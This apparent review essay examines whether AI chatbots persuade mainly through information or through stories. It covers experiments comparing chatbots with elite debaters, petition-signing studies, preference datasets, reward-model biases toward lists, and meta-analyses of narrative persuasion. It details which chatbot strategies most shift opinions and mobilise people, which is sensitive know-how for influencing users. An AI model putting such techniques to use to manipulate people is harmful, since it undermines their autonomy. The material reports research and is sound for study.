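If facts give AI its advantage, that advantage should shrink when a chatbot can't deliver them so quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, after establishing that AI had an advantage. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions, and gave them their choice of political issues, about eight hours of paid preparation and the chance to earn bonuses for doing well. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and chatbots with the information instruction moved them by 4.6 points more.

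The chatbots wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one group of chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, making it about as persuasive as debaters who had by then practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

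The practice itself had a smaller effect. It included transcripts showing what the AI would have written in the debater's place. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The information view would predict a small gain, though, because the increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation, worth about half a point at 0.30 points each.

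The limit shows that the AI's advantage depends on writing a lot, quickly. It doesn't show that the extra text has to consist of facts, because the same limit also shortens explanations, expressions of sympathy and stories. Ruth's story, at 59 words, would be too long for an average reply. The contest was also between two kinds of argument, since the AI was instructed to use information and debaters train to win with evidence. A chatbot or a novelist given room to tell a good story might have done better or worse than either.

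### What the storytelling instruction tested

The eight-instruction experiment is the only one of these with a condition called storytelling, so it matters a lot what the models wrote in that condition. Hackenburg and colleagues checked how the models carried out their instructions, but a model can follow an instruction to "build compelling narratives" without telling anything a communication researcher would call a story. For example, "Imagine a family on your street who can't let their children play outside" makes the issue vivid but has no event or outcome.

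In every set of conversations, models instructed to tell stories made at least as many claims as models with the basic instruction, and in the last set they made about 60% more. So they added narrative to facts rather than replacing facts with it. The extra claims in the last set did not make them more persuasive, which is some evidence against the idea that persuasion depends simply on the number of claims. To find out whether the models told real stories, researchers could mark the transcripts that contain at least one particular person and one event with consequences.

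Personal experience raises a separate problem. When a neighbour says that a car hit her son on Mill Lane, her story is some evidence because she is a witness. A chatbot can't be a witness, and participants had read in a consent form that they might talk to an AI, so many of them probably recognised any such claim as false or at least odd. That could have cancelled out any benefit from the stories.

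A chatbot has no personal experiences to recount. A test of what chatbots can do to people should include that limitation, but a test of whether stories persuade can avoid it, because a chatbot can tell Ruth's story without pretending to be Ruth. Green and Brock's readers responded to fiction about as strongly as to fact, which suggests that an openly invented story might also work. A fairer instruction would ask for a story about someone else instead of personal experience.

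A chat is also a poor setting for getting absorbed in a story. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Green and Brock's experiments among the sources for their storytelling instruction, but participants in those experiments read a nine-page story and didn't have to reply to anyone. In the chatbot experiments, participants first rated a political position and explained their view of it in writing. They then wrote a message before each of the AI's replies, about seven times in nine minutes. Having to keep answering gave them many chances to counterargue, and the AI's message was too obvious for Slater and Rouner's model to predict much advantage for stories.

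The result therefore provides little evidence about television drama or novels. It is more relevant to chatbots, since people do talk with them in turns. Anyone who thinks chatbots persuade especially well through stories has to explain why a storytelling instruction added nothing in such a large experiment.

### A month later

Participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions again a month later for some of the people who had talked to GPT-4o. The effect of that single short conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 in one group and from 9.0 to 3.8 in another, so between 36% and 42% of it remained. But they don't report the later results separately for each instruction, so we can't tell whether the effect of facts faded faster or more slowly than the effect of stories.

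In the same follow-up, some participants had read a single 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of having a conversation. Immediately afterwards, the message had moved them by 6.1 points, clearly less than the 8.8 points for a conversation. A month later the figures were 3.0 and 3.2, so almost all of conversation's advantage had disappeared. The information instruction's lead over storytelling was smaller to begin with, at about 2.3 points, and could have disappeared in the same way.

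Facts can have lasting effects. Costello and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments, which also used evidence against conspiracy theories, the drop in belief was essentially unchanged after two months. In those conversations, the AI responded to each person's own reasons for a belief, which may be why the effects lasted longer than those of conversations about an assigned political issue. These experiments also had no storytelling version for comparison.

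### Opinions and signatures

The strongest evidence against a general version of the information view is a study of people's behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The control group talked to an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

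In the first of two experiments, the information instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions. But it raised the share of people who signed by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others, so the extra support did not lead to extra signatures.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Information about the issue was again among the best at changing opinions, but it was the least effective at getting signatures, with an increase of 16.2 percentage points. A combined strategy, in which the AI could choose among all the others, did best with 23.7. Next came helping people plan when and how they would sign (21.2) and building up from small commitments (20.6). The other four, which fell between these and information, were:

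- stirring emotion
- appealing to the kind of person the listener wants to be
- making people imagine regret at not signing
- giving facts about what the petition could achieve

People's own reports fit this pattern. Opinions changed more in conditions where participants said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.18, but with only eight strategies, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

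Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading and mobilising are different tasks. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who did. A resident of Mill Lane who has always wanted a lower speed limit gains little from hearing about stopping distances, and may just need someone to ask her to sign now. A test that records only opinions would show almost no effect on her, even if she signed.

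This limits the information view but doesn't refute it. A gain of 16.2 points is still large, and facts remained one of the best ways to change what people think. Signing a petition is easy, and the participants were paid to take part. More demanding actions, such as getting vaccinated, might depend more on whether people are convinced.

It does not support the story view either, because none of the eight strategies was storytelling. The closest was stirring emotion, which a chatbot can do with a direct appeal and no story. In the last experiment of the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children. That experiment compared AI with people, so it does not show whether stories persuade better than facts. It is still unknown whether a chatbot that tells Ruth's story would collect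 more signatures for a 20 mph limit than one that gives stopping distances.

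## The view that preference data penalize storytelling

Some people think preference data teach models to avoid telling stories like Ruth's. They rely mainly on Movva and colleagues, who analysed seven widely used preference datasets and found that in one of them, answers labelled "narrative prose" lose by a wide margin. But that label covers any answer written in paragraphs instead of lists. The same study has other results that bear more directly on stories, and several of them favour stories.

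### Thirty-two differences

Earlier researchers usually picked a feature, such as politeness, and checked whether raters liked it. Movva and colleagues wanted to find the features in the data instead. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, and worked in three steps.

They first looked for ways in which paired answers regularly differ. They used an OpenAI model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers representing its content, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They then trained a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from only 32 features, using about four of them for each pair. Under that restriction, the network does best by learning differences that recur across many pairs. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of it, negative if answer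 B does, and zero if it doesn't distinguish them.

In the second step, GPT-5 read five pairs with high values of a feature and wrote a short description of what set the answers apart. To check the description, GPT-5 mini applied it to 300 other pairs. The researchers dropped a feature if these judgements didn't match the feature's values better than chance, which left about 20 of the 32 features in an average dataset. The average correlation was still only 0.33. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise people to look at the pairs themselves. That advice matters here because the words "narrative prose" are GPT-5's, and it wasn't asked to distinguish stories from other texts.

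The third step is a logistic regression, which estimates how a feature relates to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in word count. The regression fits α, β and γ to the choices. Including ℓ separates the feature's effect from that of length, which raters often reward.

A win-rate change of −48 points means answers with the feature win about 26% of the time and competing answers win 74%, since 26 − 74 = −48. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that learned this pattern would score answers with the feature about one point lower.

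Each regression contains only one feature, so its estimate also includes the effects of features that tend to occur with it. Adding up the win-rate changes would therefore count some effects twice.

Together, the features predict choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they score 0.67 on average, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. The gap is much wider (0.59 against 0.79) in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. Raters there must respond to many things the features don't capture, possibly including the quality of a story.

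### Stories the raters never saw

The first two steps don't use the raters' choices. They show what a dataset can measure, which depends on who or what wrote the answers. Movva and colleagues illustrate this with PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose creators gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers come from 21 different models and differ mostly in style, in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to make their values diverse. These answers are fairly uniform in style but differ in content, for example in whether they recommend luxury or thrift.

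None of the 31 labelled features in Community Alignment concerns characters, events or anecdotes. The model may have written almost no stories, or some but too few for a 32-feature analysis to pick up. When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 features, they found 72 distinct ones in this dataset instead of 24, so a finer search might find one for stories. Without such a feature, Community Alignment can't show whether raters dislike stories.

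A model trained on such data would learn nothing about stories directly. But a reward model has to score every answer, even one unlike any in its training data. It might score Ruth's story using what it has learned about paragraphs, so raters' opinions of paragraphs still matter.

### Paragraphs and lists

The case against stories in Community Alignment consists of three features, all among the four that raters liked least:

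- "uses narrative prose, not lists" (−48 points)
- "provides unstructured narrative prose without an outline or letter template" (−35)
- offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (−25)

All three are statistically significant and common. The first distinguishes the two answers in 16% of pairs, the second in 10% and the third in 27%. Someone who believes raters penalize stories can point out that Ruth's story is unstructured prose with no practical details and so has everything these raters marked down.

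The first label is less damning when quoted in full: "presents information in narrative prose, not as an itemized list". Movva and colleagues themselves describe the feature as paragraphs instead of bullet points, so the argument about stopping distances also counts as narrative prose. One rater, who had asked about a cycling trip along the Californian coast, explained that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". The rater was choosing between ways of setting out a route, neither of which had to be a story.

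The second feature concerns requests for drafts. If a resident asks for help with a letter to the council, one answer might give a template with a greeting and a place for the signature, while another uses plain paragraphs. Raters may want an outline even for creative work. One rater, who had asked for a plot outline for a 20-minute film or play, praised the chosen answer for being the most structured.

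The third feature is about content, namely reflections on what a place means to its people. These aren't stories either, because nothing has to happen in them. Raters most liked the opposite feature, a direct answer with concrete suggestions (+36). Answers that avoid personalization and use "impersonal, analytical descriptions" lose by 9 points, but that figure should be positive if these raters disliked everything that stories have in common.

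The first preference could still penalize stories indirectly, because people rarely write stories as bulleted lists. A reward model that gives lower scores to paragraphs will tend to give lower scores to stories, but it will penalize an argument in paragraphs just as much. The penalty would then make a model less likely to write Ruth's story than a list of reasons, but no less likely to write it than an essay on road safety.

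### The same answer with and without bullet points

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differ mainly in one way, because real pairs differ in many ways at once. They took 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on the answers of competing models, and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each as a list. GPT-4o then rewrote the list as ordinary text, so that both versions had been edited in the same way. In one example, a sentence naming three benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list of the same benefits.

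The reward models in the study preferred the list 89.5% of the time. Three people judged each pair, and the models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of cases, less often than for any of the other four features studied. For jargon and vague answers, they disagreed with people more than half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer had list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, a win-rate change of about +31. The reward models seem to have exaggerated a mild preference for jargon, but exaggeration may not fully explain the rise from 65.5% to 89.5% for lists, because the people who judged the rewritten pairs also preferred lists more strongly than the raters in the training data did. The researchers suggest that a feature stands out more when little else differs.

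They then tried to correct the bias by adding training pairs in which the answer with list formatting lost. This weakened the reward models' preference for lists, but their choices then differed from people's in 17.3% of cases, up from 12.6%. The original preference for lists was apparently about right for short questions like these.

There is therefore strong evidence that readers of AI answers usually prefer lists to paragraphs, and that reward models have learned this preference. It isn't universal, though. In PRISM, a single general answer without lists or steps has a small advantage (+5). Arena users slightly favour answers without lists or multiple options (+6), although they clearly like headings and bold type (+19).

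The same method could be used to test stories, which Bharadwaj and colleagues did not include among their five features. GPT-4o could rewrite an argument in paragraphs as a story in paragraphs, much as Freeman and colleagues presented the same drug facts in two forms. Comparing a reward model's scores for the two versions would be more informative than any figure about bullet points.

### Sustainability at a formal event

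Raters can also reject something because it doesn't belong in the answer. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability lose by 34 points, almost as much as those without an outline or template. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the environmental advice didn't fit the request. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event received advice on renting clothes or buying them second-hand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told about the carbon footprint of web hosting. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

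A story could lose in the same way. A person who asks how to sketch a face probably doesn't want to read about a painter's childhood. That preference is about relevance, so someone who asks why they should care about the speed limit on Mill Lane might still want a story.

The method can't easily separate the two cases, because the embeddings represent the answers without the prompts. A feature's win-rate change is an average over requests that suit a story and requests that don't. When Movva and colleagues added the prompt, their predictions of choices improved only slightly on average (from 0.717 to 0.726, where 0.5 is guessing), but the gain was larger in HH-RLHF (from 0.647 to 0.674).

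A reward model reads the prompt, so it could learn that stories belong in some answers and not in others. But it could also learn to score stories lower whatever the prompt. Movva and colleagues warn developers about a similar problem with sustainability, which a reward model might penalize even in answers to questions where the environment matters. The warning would also apply to stories if the data contained enough unwanted ones.

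### Raters who prefer paragraphs

Some raters may have the opposite preference even though the average is −48. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could let the coefficient β vary between raters, assuming a normal distribution and estimating its mean and standard deviation. For paragraphs instead of lists, the mean is −0.37 and the standard deviation is 0.42. Zero is almost 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, so by this estimate about 18% of raters prefer paragraphs.

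No other feature divided raters as much. The next largest standard deviation is 0.22, for drafts without an outline or template. The same calculation suggests that about 13% of raters prefer such drafts and about 11% prefer cultural or spiritual reflections to practical details.

Raters' opinions on paragraphs vary with age, education and gender, and their opinions on cultural reflections vary with education and politics. A dataset with a different mix of raters could therefore yield a different average. Developers who want to serve the minority don't need much data, since Movva and colleagues predicted a rater's choices slightly better after fitting this one coefficient to no more than 16 of that person's conversations. A standard reward model learns one score for everybody, so the majority's preference overrides that of the 18%.

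### Anecdotes

The other datasets are more useful for evidence about stories themselves. The table lists the features in five of them that come closest to anecdotes or fiction. Many labels describe an absence, so a negative number can indicate a preference for stories. The fourth column gives the interpretation.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Win-rate change | For or against stories | Significant |
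|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Gives a long, detailed explanation or a personal anecdote | +29 | For | Yes |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | For | Yes |
| Reddit | Gives general advice, not personal anecdotes | +7 | Against | Yes |
| Reddit | Leaves out real-world references and personal anecdotes | −3 | For | No |
| PRISM | Gives impersonal, practical advice without anecdotes or digressions | −6 | For | Borderline |
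| PRISM | Shares personal experiences or opinions in the first person | +2 | For | No |
| HH-RLHF | Gives guidance or asks questions instead of sharing opinions or experiences | −3 | For | Borderline |
| Tulu | Does not use imaginative or fictional storytelling | −12 | For | Yes |
| Tulu | Writes creative or narrative content instead of analysis or administrative text | −8 | Against | Yes |
| Tulu | Uses imaginative, descriptive narrative prose | −4 | Against | Borderline |
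| Arena | Provides the requested creative content without extra commentary | +5 | For | Borderline |
| Arena | Produces creative content, not factual content | −3 | Against | No |

After Movva and colleagues corrected for the number of features they tested, 12 of 25 labelled features were significant on Reddit, 13 of 23 in PRISM, 15 of 24 in HH-RLHF, 15 of 19 in Tulu and 7 of 22 in Arena. The last column is an estimate based on these counts and each feature's size and frequency.

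Most of the rows about anecdotes favour them. The largest figures come from Reddit, where forum users write both comments in a pair and other users' votes decide which is preferred. The preferred comment needed at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Comments that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance won about 55% of these comparisons.

The labels make it hard to know how much of each effect comes from anecdotes. The feature with the +29 effect also covers long explanations, and encouragement may account for much of the +10. In the third row, Reddit users prefer general advice to personal anecdotes by 7 points. These results needn't conflict, since users prefer different comments in a grief forum than in a plumbing forum, and Movva and colleagues combined data from many forums, taking at most 1,000 pairs from each.

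Reddit anecdotes can also be real testimony, which a chatbot's can't. Datasets of model-written answers are a better guide to how people react to a chatbot's anecdotes, and they show small effects. PRISM's raters chose impersonal advice without anecdotes about 47% of the time. HH-RLHF's raters chose guidance without opinions or experiences between 48% and 49% of the time, but because that label combines the two, the preference may have nothing to do with anecdotes.

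None of these datasets shows a general penalty for anecdotes. Forum users often reward them, and raters of AI answers seem mostly indifferent to them. This counts against the view that preference data penalize storytelling, because an anecdote is the kind of story a chatbot would most naturally use to make a point.

### Fiction on request

Tulu, a mixture of preference data for training a family of open models, contains the only feature whose label includes the word "storytelling". Answers without imaginative or fictional storytelling lose by 12 points, so answers with it win about 56% of the time. But answers with creative or narrative content instead of analysis lose by 8 points, winning only about 46% of the time.

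The two figures are compatible if they come from different kinds of requests. Someone who asks for a bedtime story will prefer a story to tips on writing one, and someone who asks for an analysis of a report will prefer that to a tale about the people in it. The regression can't confirm this explanation because the embeddings leave out the prompts, but anyone with the dataset could check it by sorting the pairs according to the user's request.

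Arena offers some support. Its users vote against refusals more than against anything else (−31). Movva and colleagues print four of the pairs in which this feature is strongest, and all four come from requests for fiction, including a script for a cartoon and an interview with an invented plane crash survivor. Each time, one model declined because the material was sexual or otherwise disturbing, the other wrote it, and the user chose the fiction. These users were not put off by stories, although they may just have wanted a model that did as they asked.

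Developers who clean up such data could end up penalizing some fiction. Movva and colleagues reversed the raters' choices in up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal counted as the better answer. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%. It did no worse on the other parts of the test, such as maths and following instructions. Those parts don't measure whether the model also scores harmless fiction with dark themes lower than before, which it may do if the four printed pairs are typical. An obvious way to check would be to try a story about a girl's murder at a mall, like the one Green and Brock gave their students.

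Raters seem to prefer fiction when they have asked for a story, but not when they want an analysis. A model that learned this preference well would still write stories when asked, but would rarely include one unprompted in an argument about speed limits.

### One story out of four

So far the comparisons have been between stories and something else. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether reward models can tell which of several stories people like best. Its benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 items, each with a premise, one preferred story and three rejected ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

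The best model, GPT-4o acting as a judge, picked the preferred story in 66.3% of cases. Dedicated reward models did much worse, with the best at 49.7%, several below 25%, and the lowest at 14.9%. A model can score that low only by consistently favouring the wrong kind of story. Two Skywork reward models, trained on the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, scored 31.0% and 32.7%. Reward models trained on those data thus agree with people about lists most of the time, but are little better than chance at recognising the preferred story.

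Xia and colleagues also found that existing models did worse when a person had written the preferred story and AI models had written the rejected ones. They suggest that models favour machine-written text, and that reward models of this kind can't be used to train a language model to write as people do.

To decide which machine-written stories were "preferred", four other AI models first scored them for qualities such as coherence, creativity and characterization. If their rankings broadly agreed, the majority decided and people checked the result. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. The benchmark therefore partly measures agreement with other AI models, which may help GPT-4o, since it was also one of the four models that wrote the candidate stories. All the systems tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

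The poor scores seem to come from a lack of suitable training data more than from a limit on what a reward model can learn. Xia and colleagues built about 100,000 pairs of stories and trained a fairly small model (8 billion parameters) on them, which raised its score from 53.5% to 75.0%. Some of the pairs used readership figures from a Chinese literary website. Others paired a person's story with a version that an AI had deliberately damaged, for example by changing only the ending. The researchers assumed that the original was better and checked this on 20 samples.

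StoryRMB can't show a penalty for storytelling, since every answer in it is a story. It shows instead that general preference data carry little information about what makes one story better than another. A model trained on such data may write fiction when asked but have had poor guidance on how to write it well. Even a perfect score on StoryRMB would be weak evidence of persuasiveness, because nobody asked the judges whether a story had changed their minds. A story about a driver on Mill Lane could win on coherence and creativity without changing any reader's view of the speed limit.

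## Whether stories persuade more, or for longer, than arguments

A model that told fewer stories would be less persuasive only if its stories persuaded people better than the arguments it gave instead. Researchers have compared stories and arguments for decades, using messages written by people. Stories tend to have a small advantage in changing what people intend to do, and little or none in changing what they believe. The advantage may be larger a day later, because people quickly forget bare statistics.

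### What the story competes with

Much of the disagreement between meta-analyses comes from whether they compare a story with no message or with another message. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled comparisons between stories and control conditions, such as no message or an unrelated one, and found fairly large effects.

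The effects are smaller when stories are compared with other kinds of messages. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) and *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) both found stories slightly more persuasive than non-narrative messages. But Allen and Preiss (1997) found statistical evidence more persuasive than narrative examples. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions.

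*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) made both kinds of comparison for film, television and radio. The table gives the pooled results in standard deviations, with correlations converted by d = 2r / √(1 − r²). Positive figures favour the story.

| Meta-analysis | What the story competed with | Comparisons or studies | Story's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
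| Braddock and Dillard | No message or an unrelated one | 28 to 40 for beliefs, attitudes and intentions; 5 for behaviour | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 63 | 0.24 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | A message with equivalent information but no story | 14 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Oschatz and Marker | A non-narrative message | 14 | 0.14 |
| Shen and colleagues | A non-narrative health message | 25 | 0.13 |
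| Allen and Preiss | Statistics | 15 | −0.20 |

The first two rows show that stories can change minds compared with no message, but arguments probably can too. An advantage of 0.14 over another message means the average person who received the story was more persuaded than about 56% of those who received the other message.

Rahmani and colleagues estimate that a story beats no message by 0.24 and an equivalent message by 0.23. These figures are probably so close because the second is imprecise, not because the equivalent message has almost no effect. The second figure comes from only 14 comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.60, which allows for anything from a modest advantage for the other message to a large one for the story. Rahmani and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

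"Non-narrative message" is also a broad category. Oschatz and Marker give brochures in a doctor's office as an example, and a story that persuades more than a dull brochure may not persuade more than a good argument. Krause and Rucker reported in 2020 that putting facts into a story makes them more persuasive when the facts are weak and less persuasive when they are strong. They attribute this to the story drawing attention away from the facts. A reader absorbed in Ruth's drive might not notice that an argument for the lower speed limit is bad, but might also pay less attention to the stopping distances, which are a good argument for it. Average results therefore depend partly on how strong the facts were in the experiments researchers ran.

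### Beliefs and intentions

The meta-analyses agree more closely when the outcomes are separated. In this table, all the figures compare stories with non-narrative messages.

| Outcome | Oschatz and Marker, immediately | Oschatz and Marker, after a delay | Rahmani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.44 (not significant) |
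| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Behaviour | Not measured | 0.15 | 0.14 (not significant) |

None of these comparisons shows a reliable advantage for stories in changing beliefs, and Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics did better. They also found that stories changed intentions more, as did Oschatz and Marker. Their results differ on attitudes, perhaps because statistics persuade more than the mix of leaflets, lectures and videos counted as non-narrative.

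Ruth's story could plausibly change a driver's intentions more than her beliefs. It contains no information about how often cars hit children on streets like Mill Lane, so the driver has little reason to revise her estimate, but she may still decide to slow down. Zebregs and colleagues suggest that beliefs and attitudes, like statistics, mainly involve thinking, while intentions, like stories, have more to do with feelings. They offered this to explain their results but didn't test it separately. The explanation fits the gap between opinions and signatures in the petition experiment, although none of the strategies there was storytelling.

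The choice of topics may favour stories, because all but two of the studies that Oschatz and Marker pooled were about health. Many people already accept that cancer screening is a good idea and only need a reason to book an appointment, so a message can succeed without changing their opinion. A message supporting a lower speed limit has to persuade people who oppose it. In comparisons of stories with no message or an unrelated one, Rahmani and colleagues found somewhat larger effects on prejudice than on other subjects, but the difference fell short of statistical significance.

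It is unclear whether stories persuade less in print than in audio or video, which matters for chatbots because they mostly write. Shen and colleagues found significant effects for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. In Oschatz and Marker's figures, stories had a larger immediate advantage in print (0.23) than in audio and video (0.08), though that difference could be due to chance.

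Stories may also have an advantage that these experiments can't detect, because participants usually have to read or watch whatever they are given. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be attracting people who would avoid an openly persuasive message. None of their comparisons between stories and other messages let people choose whether to read or watch. Attracting an audience may matter less for a chatbot, since its user has already started the conversation.

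Forced attention may also exaggerate effects. In the comparisons with no message or an unrelated one, the average effect was 0.32 in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, where the interval included zero.

### Effects over weeks and months

Green and Brock predicted that the effects of stories would last longer than those of arguments. Oschatz and Marker tested this by pooling 14 studies that measured people's views right after a single message and again 1 to 180 days later. The advantage of stories was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, which is not a reliable change. They concluded that the effects of both kinds of message fade together. However, they pooled only the difference between the two effects, so their figures don't show how much of either remained.

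They also estimated how the gap changed with the length of the delay, which they measured in days. The estimate was −0.002, which they described as close to zero. If that is the change per day, the gap would shrink by 0.12 over two months, which is most of the advantage. The estimate comes from comparing different studies with different delays, so differences between their messages may explain it. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the advantage lasts indefinitely.

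A stronger claim is that a story's effect grows after people finish it, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. Appel and Richter reported this for fiction in 2007. One possible reason, according to Oschatz and Marker, is that people keep thinking about the characters and start to notice related information. But they found no sign of a sleeper effect in the pooled results.

Being absorbed in the story, which researchers call transportation, didn't explain the delayed advantage either. It accounted for only about 0.01 of the immediate effect and no detectable part of the later one, but few of the studies had measured it and the analysis had little statistical power.

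Rahmani and colleagues found that stories had an average effect of 0.27 in studies that measured views immediately and 0.20 in those that waited more than a day. These are mostly different studies, so the small gap is weak evidence of how fast effects fade. Almost all researchers who measured both short-term and longer-term effects found a decline. Some effects were still present more than a year later, but there is little evidence that effects usually grow.

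A story doesn't need to grow in influence to overtake an argument, however. It only needs to fade more slowly.

### One day later

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, designed an experiment to isolate the role of memory. Participants guessed the probability that a randomly selected review of a hypothetical product was positive. They knew nothing about the product at first, so the natural starting point was 50%.

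For one product, participants received a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read about a single review. In one of these stories, a man called Justin went to a restaurant where the raw fish looked stale, the waiter was rude and the food was slow to arrive. For a third product, they received no further information. They made their guesses immediately and again the next day, and more accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning $30. The final sample had 985 people.

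| | Effect immediately | Effect after one day | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.63 points | 5.60 points | 73% |
| Story | 18.26 points | 12.33 points | 32% |

The published version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) reports the same rates of loss. The statistic had a slightly larger effect at first, but a day later the story's effect was more than twice the statistic's.

At these rates, even a much weaker story can be ahead the next day. Suppose a statistic about accidents raises a driver's estimate of the danger on Mill Lane by 20 points, while Ruth's story raises it by only 12. After one day:

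- statistic: 20 × 0.27 = 5.4 points
- story: 12 × 0.68 = 8.2 points

The two effects would end up equal if the story had started with 0.27 / 0.68, or about 40%, of the statistic's effect. A researcher who asked only once, right after the message, would conclude that the statistic worked better. In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Graeber and colleagues therefore recommend statistics when people will act soon after hearing a message, and stories when there is a delay.

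The difference came almost entirely from forgetting. The next day, 61% of participants could recall that they had received a story and whether it was positive or negative, compared with 27% for the statistic. Only 7% remembered the exact figures. Among people who remembered what they had received, the statistic's effect lasted about as well as the story's.

Graeber and colleagues explain the forgetting by interference, meaning that similar memories get in each other's way. "4 of 13" is easy to confuse with a figure about another product, but Justin's stale fish belongs only to the restaurant. Further experiments supported this explanation:

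- The gap between stories and statistics widened as the number of products rose from one to three and then to six.
- Stories faded faster when their details resembled those of other stories.
- Statistics lasted longer when participants had to imagine a typical review to go with them.

Arguments might therefore have some of the same lasting effect if they included a few distinctive details. The argument for the lower speed limit already has one, the image of a child stepping into the road. Emotion seems to matter less than distinctiveness. When the story's details were neutral in tone, 49% of participants still remembered its type and direction correctly, well above the figure for statistics.

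A count of reviews is also a poor substitute for an argument because it doesn't explain why customers liked or disliked the product. People may remember an explanation better than a number. The GPT-4o conversations described earlier kept a larger share of their effect after a month than these statistics did after a day, so we shouldn't assume that a chatbot's well-explained case loses 73% of its effect in a day.

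The result supports Green and Brock's prediction that stories last because they are easy to remember, but it doesn't show whether stories make people argue back less. Participants had little reason to argue back, since they had no stake in a hypothetical restaurant and could earn money by using the information well.

### After a correction

People may still give up a lasting belief when someone shows them that it rests on false information. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, tested this with 1,500 participants and four hypothetical companies. Analysts had evaluated each company, and participants guessed what share of the evaluations were positive, again starting from 50%. They saw one analyst's verdict, either alone (a "statistic" in the paper's terms) or followed by a paragraph explaining it (a "story").

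Participants knew there was an even chance that the verdict was about a different company. After a first guess, they learned whether it was and guessed again. If the verdict was about another company, it was irrelevant, and the second guess should have gone back to 50%.

After a bare verdict, guesses stayed 1.3 points away from 50% in the direction of the verdict, compared with 4.2 points after a verdict with an explanation. The gap of about 3 points remained when participants knew in advance that the information was irrelevant, and also when they had to confirm that they had read the correction, so they hadn't simply missed it. They were also more confident in their guesses after an explained verdict, although those guesses were further from the correct answer. About a third of the average effect appeared among people who said the story hadn't influenced them.

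Nobody in the experiment made a counterargument, so this doesn't show the resistance to counterargument that the theory of narrative persuasion describes, though it may look similar. The correction told participants that the information was about another company. It gave them no reason to take the opposite view of the company they had just heard praised or criticised.

Musolff and colleagues propose instead that a vivid description leads people to imagine similar companies, which shifts their starting point up or down. In their account, when people learn that the information is irrelevant, they take back the conclusion they drew from it, but the shifted starting point remains. Their evidence is that participants reported more vivid mental images after a discredited story than after a discredited statistic. When participants described the company aloud, the emotional tone of their voices also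 followed the discredited story more closely. This mechanism is closer to Green and Brock's idea that mental images change beliefs than to Slater and Rouner's idea that absorbed people argue less.

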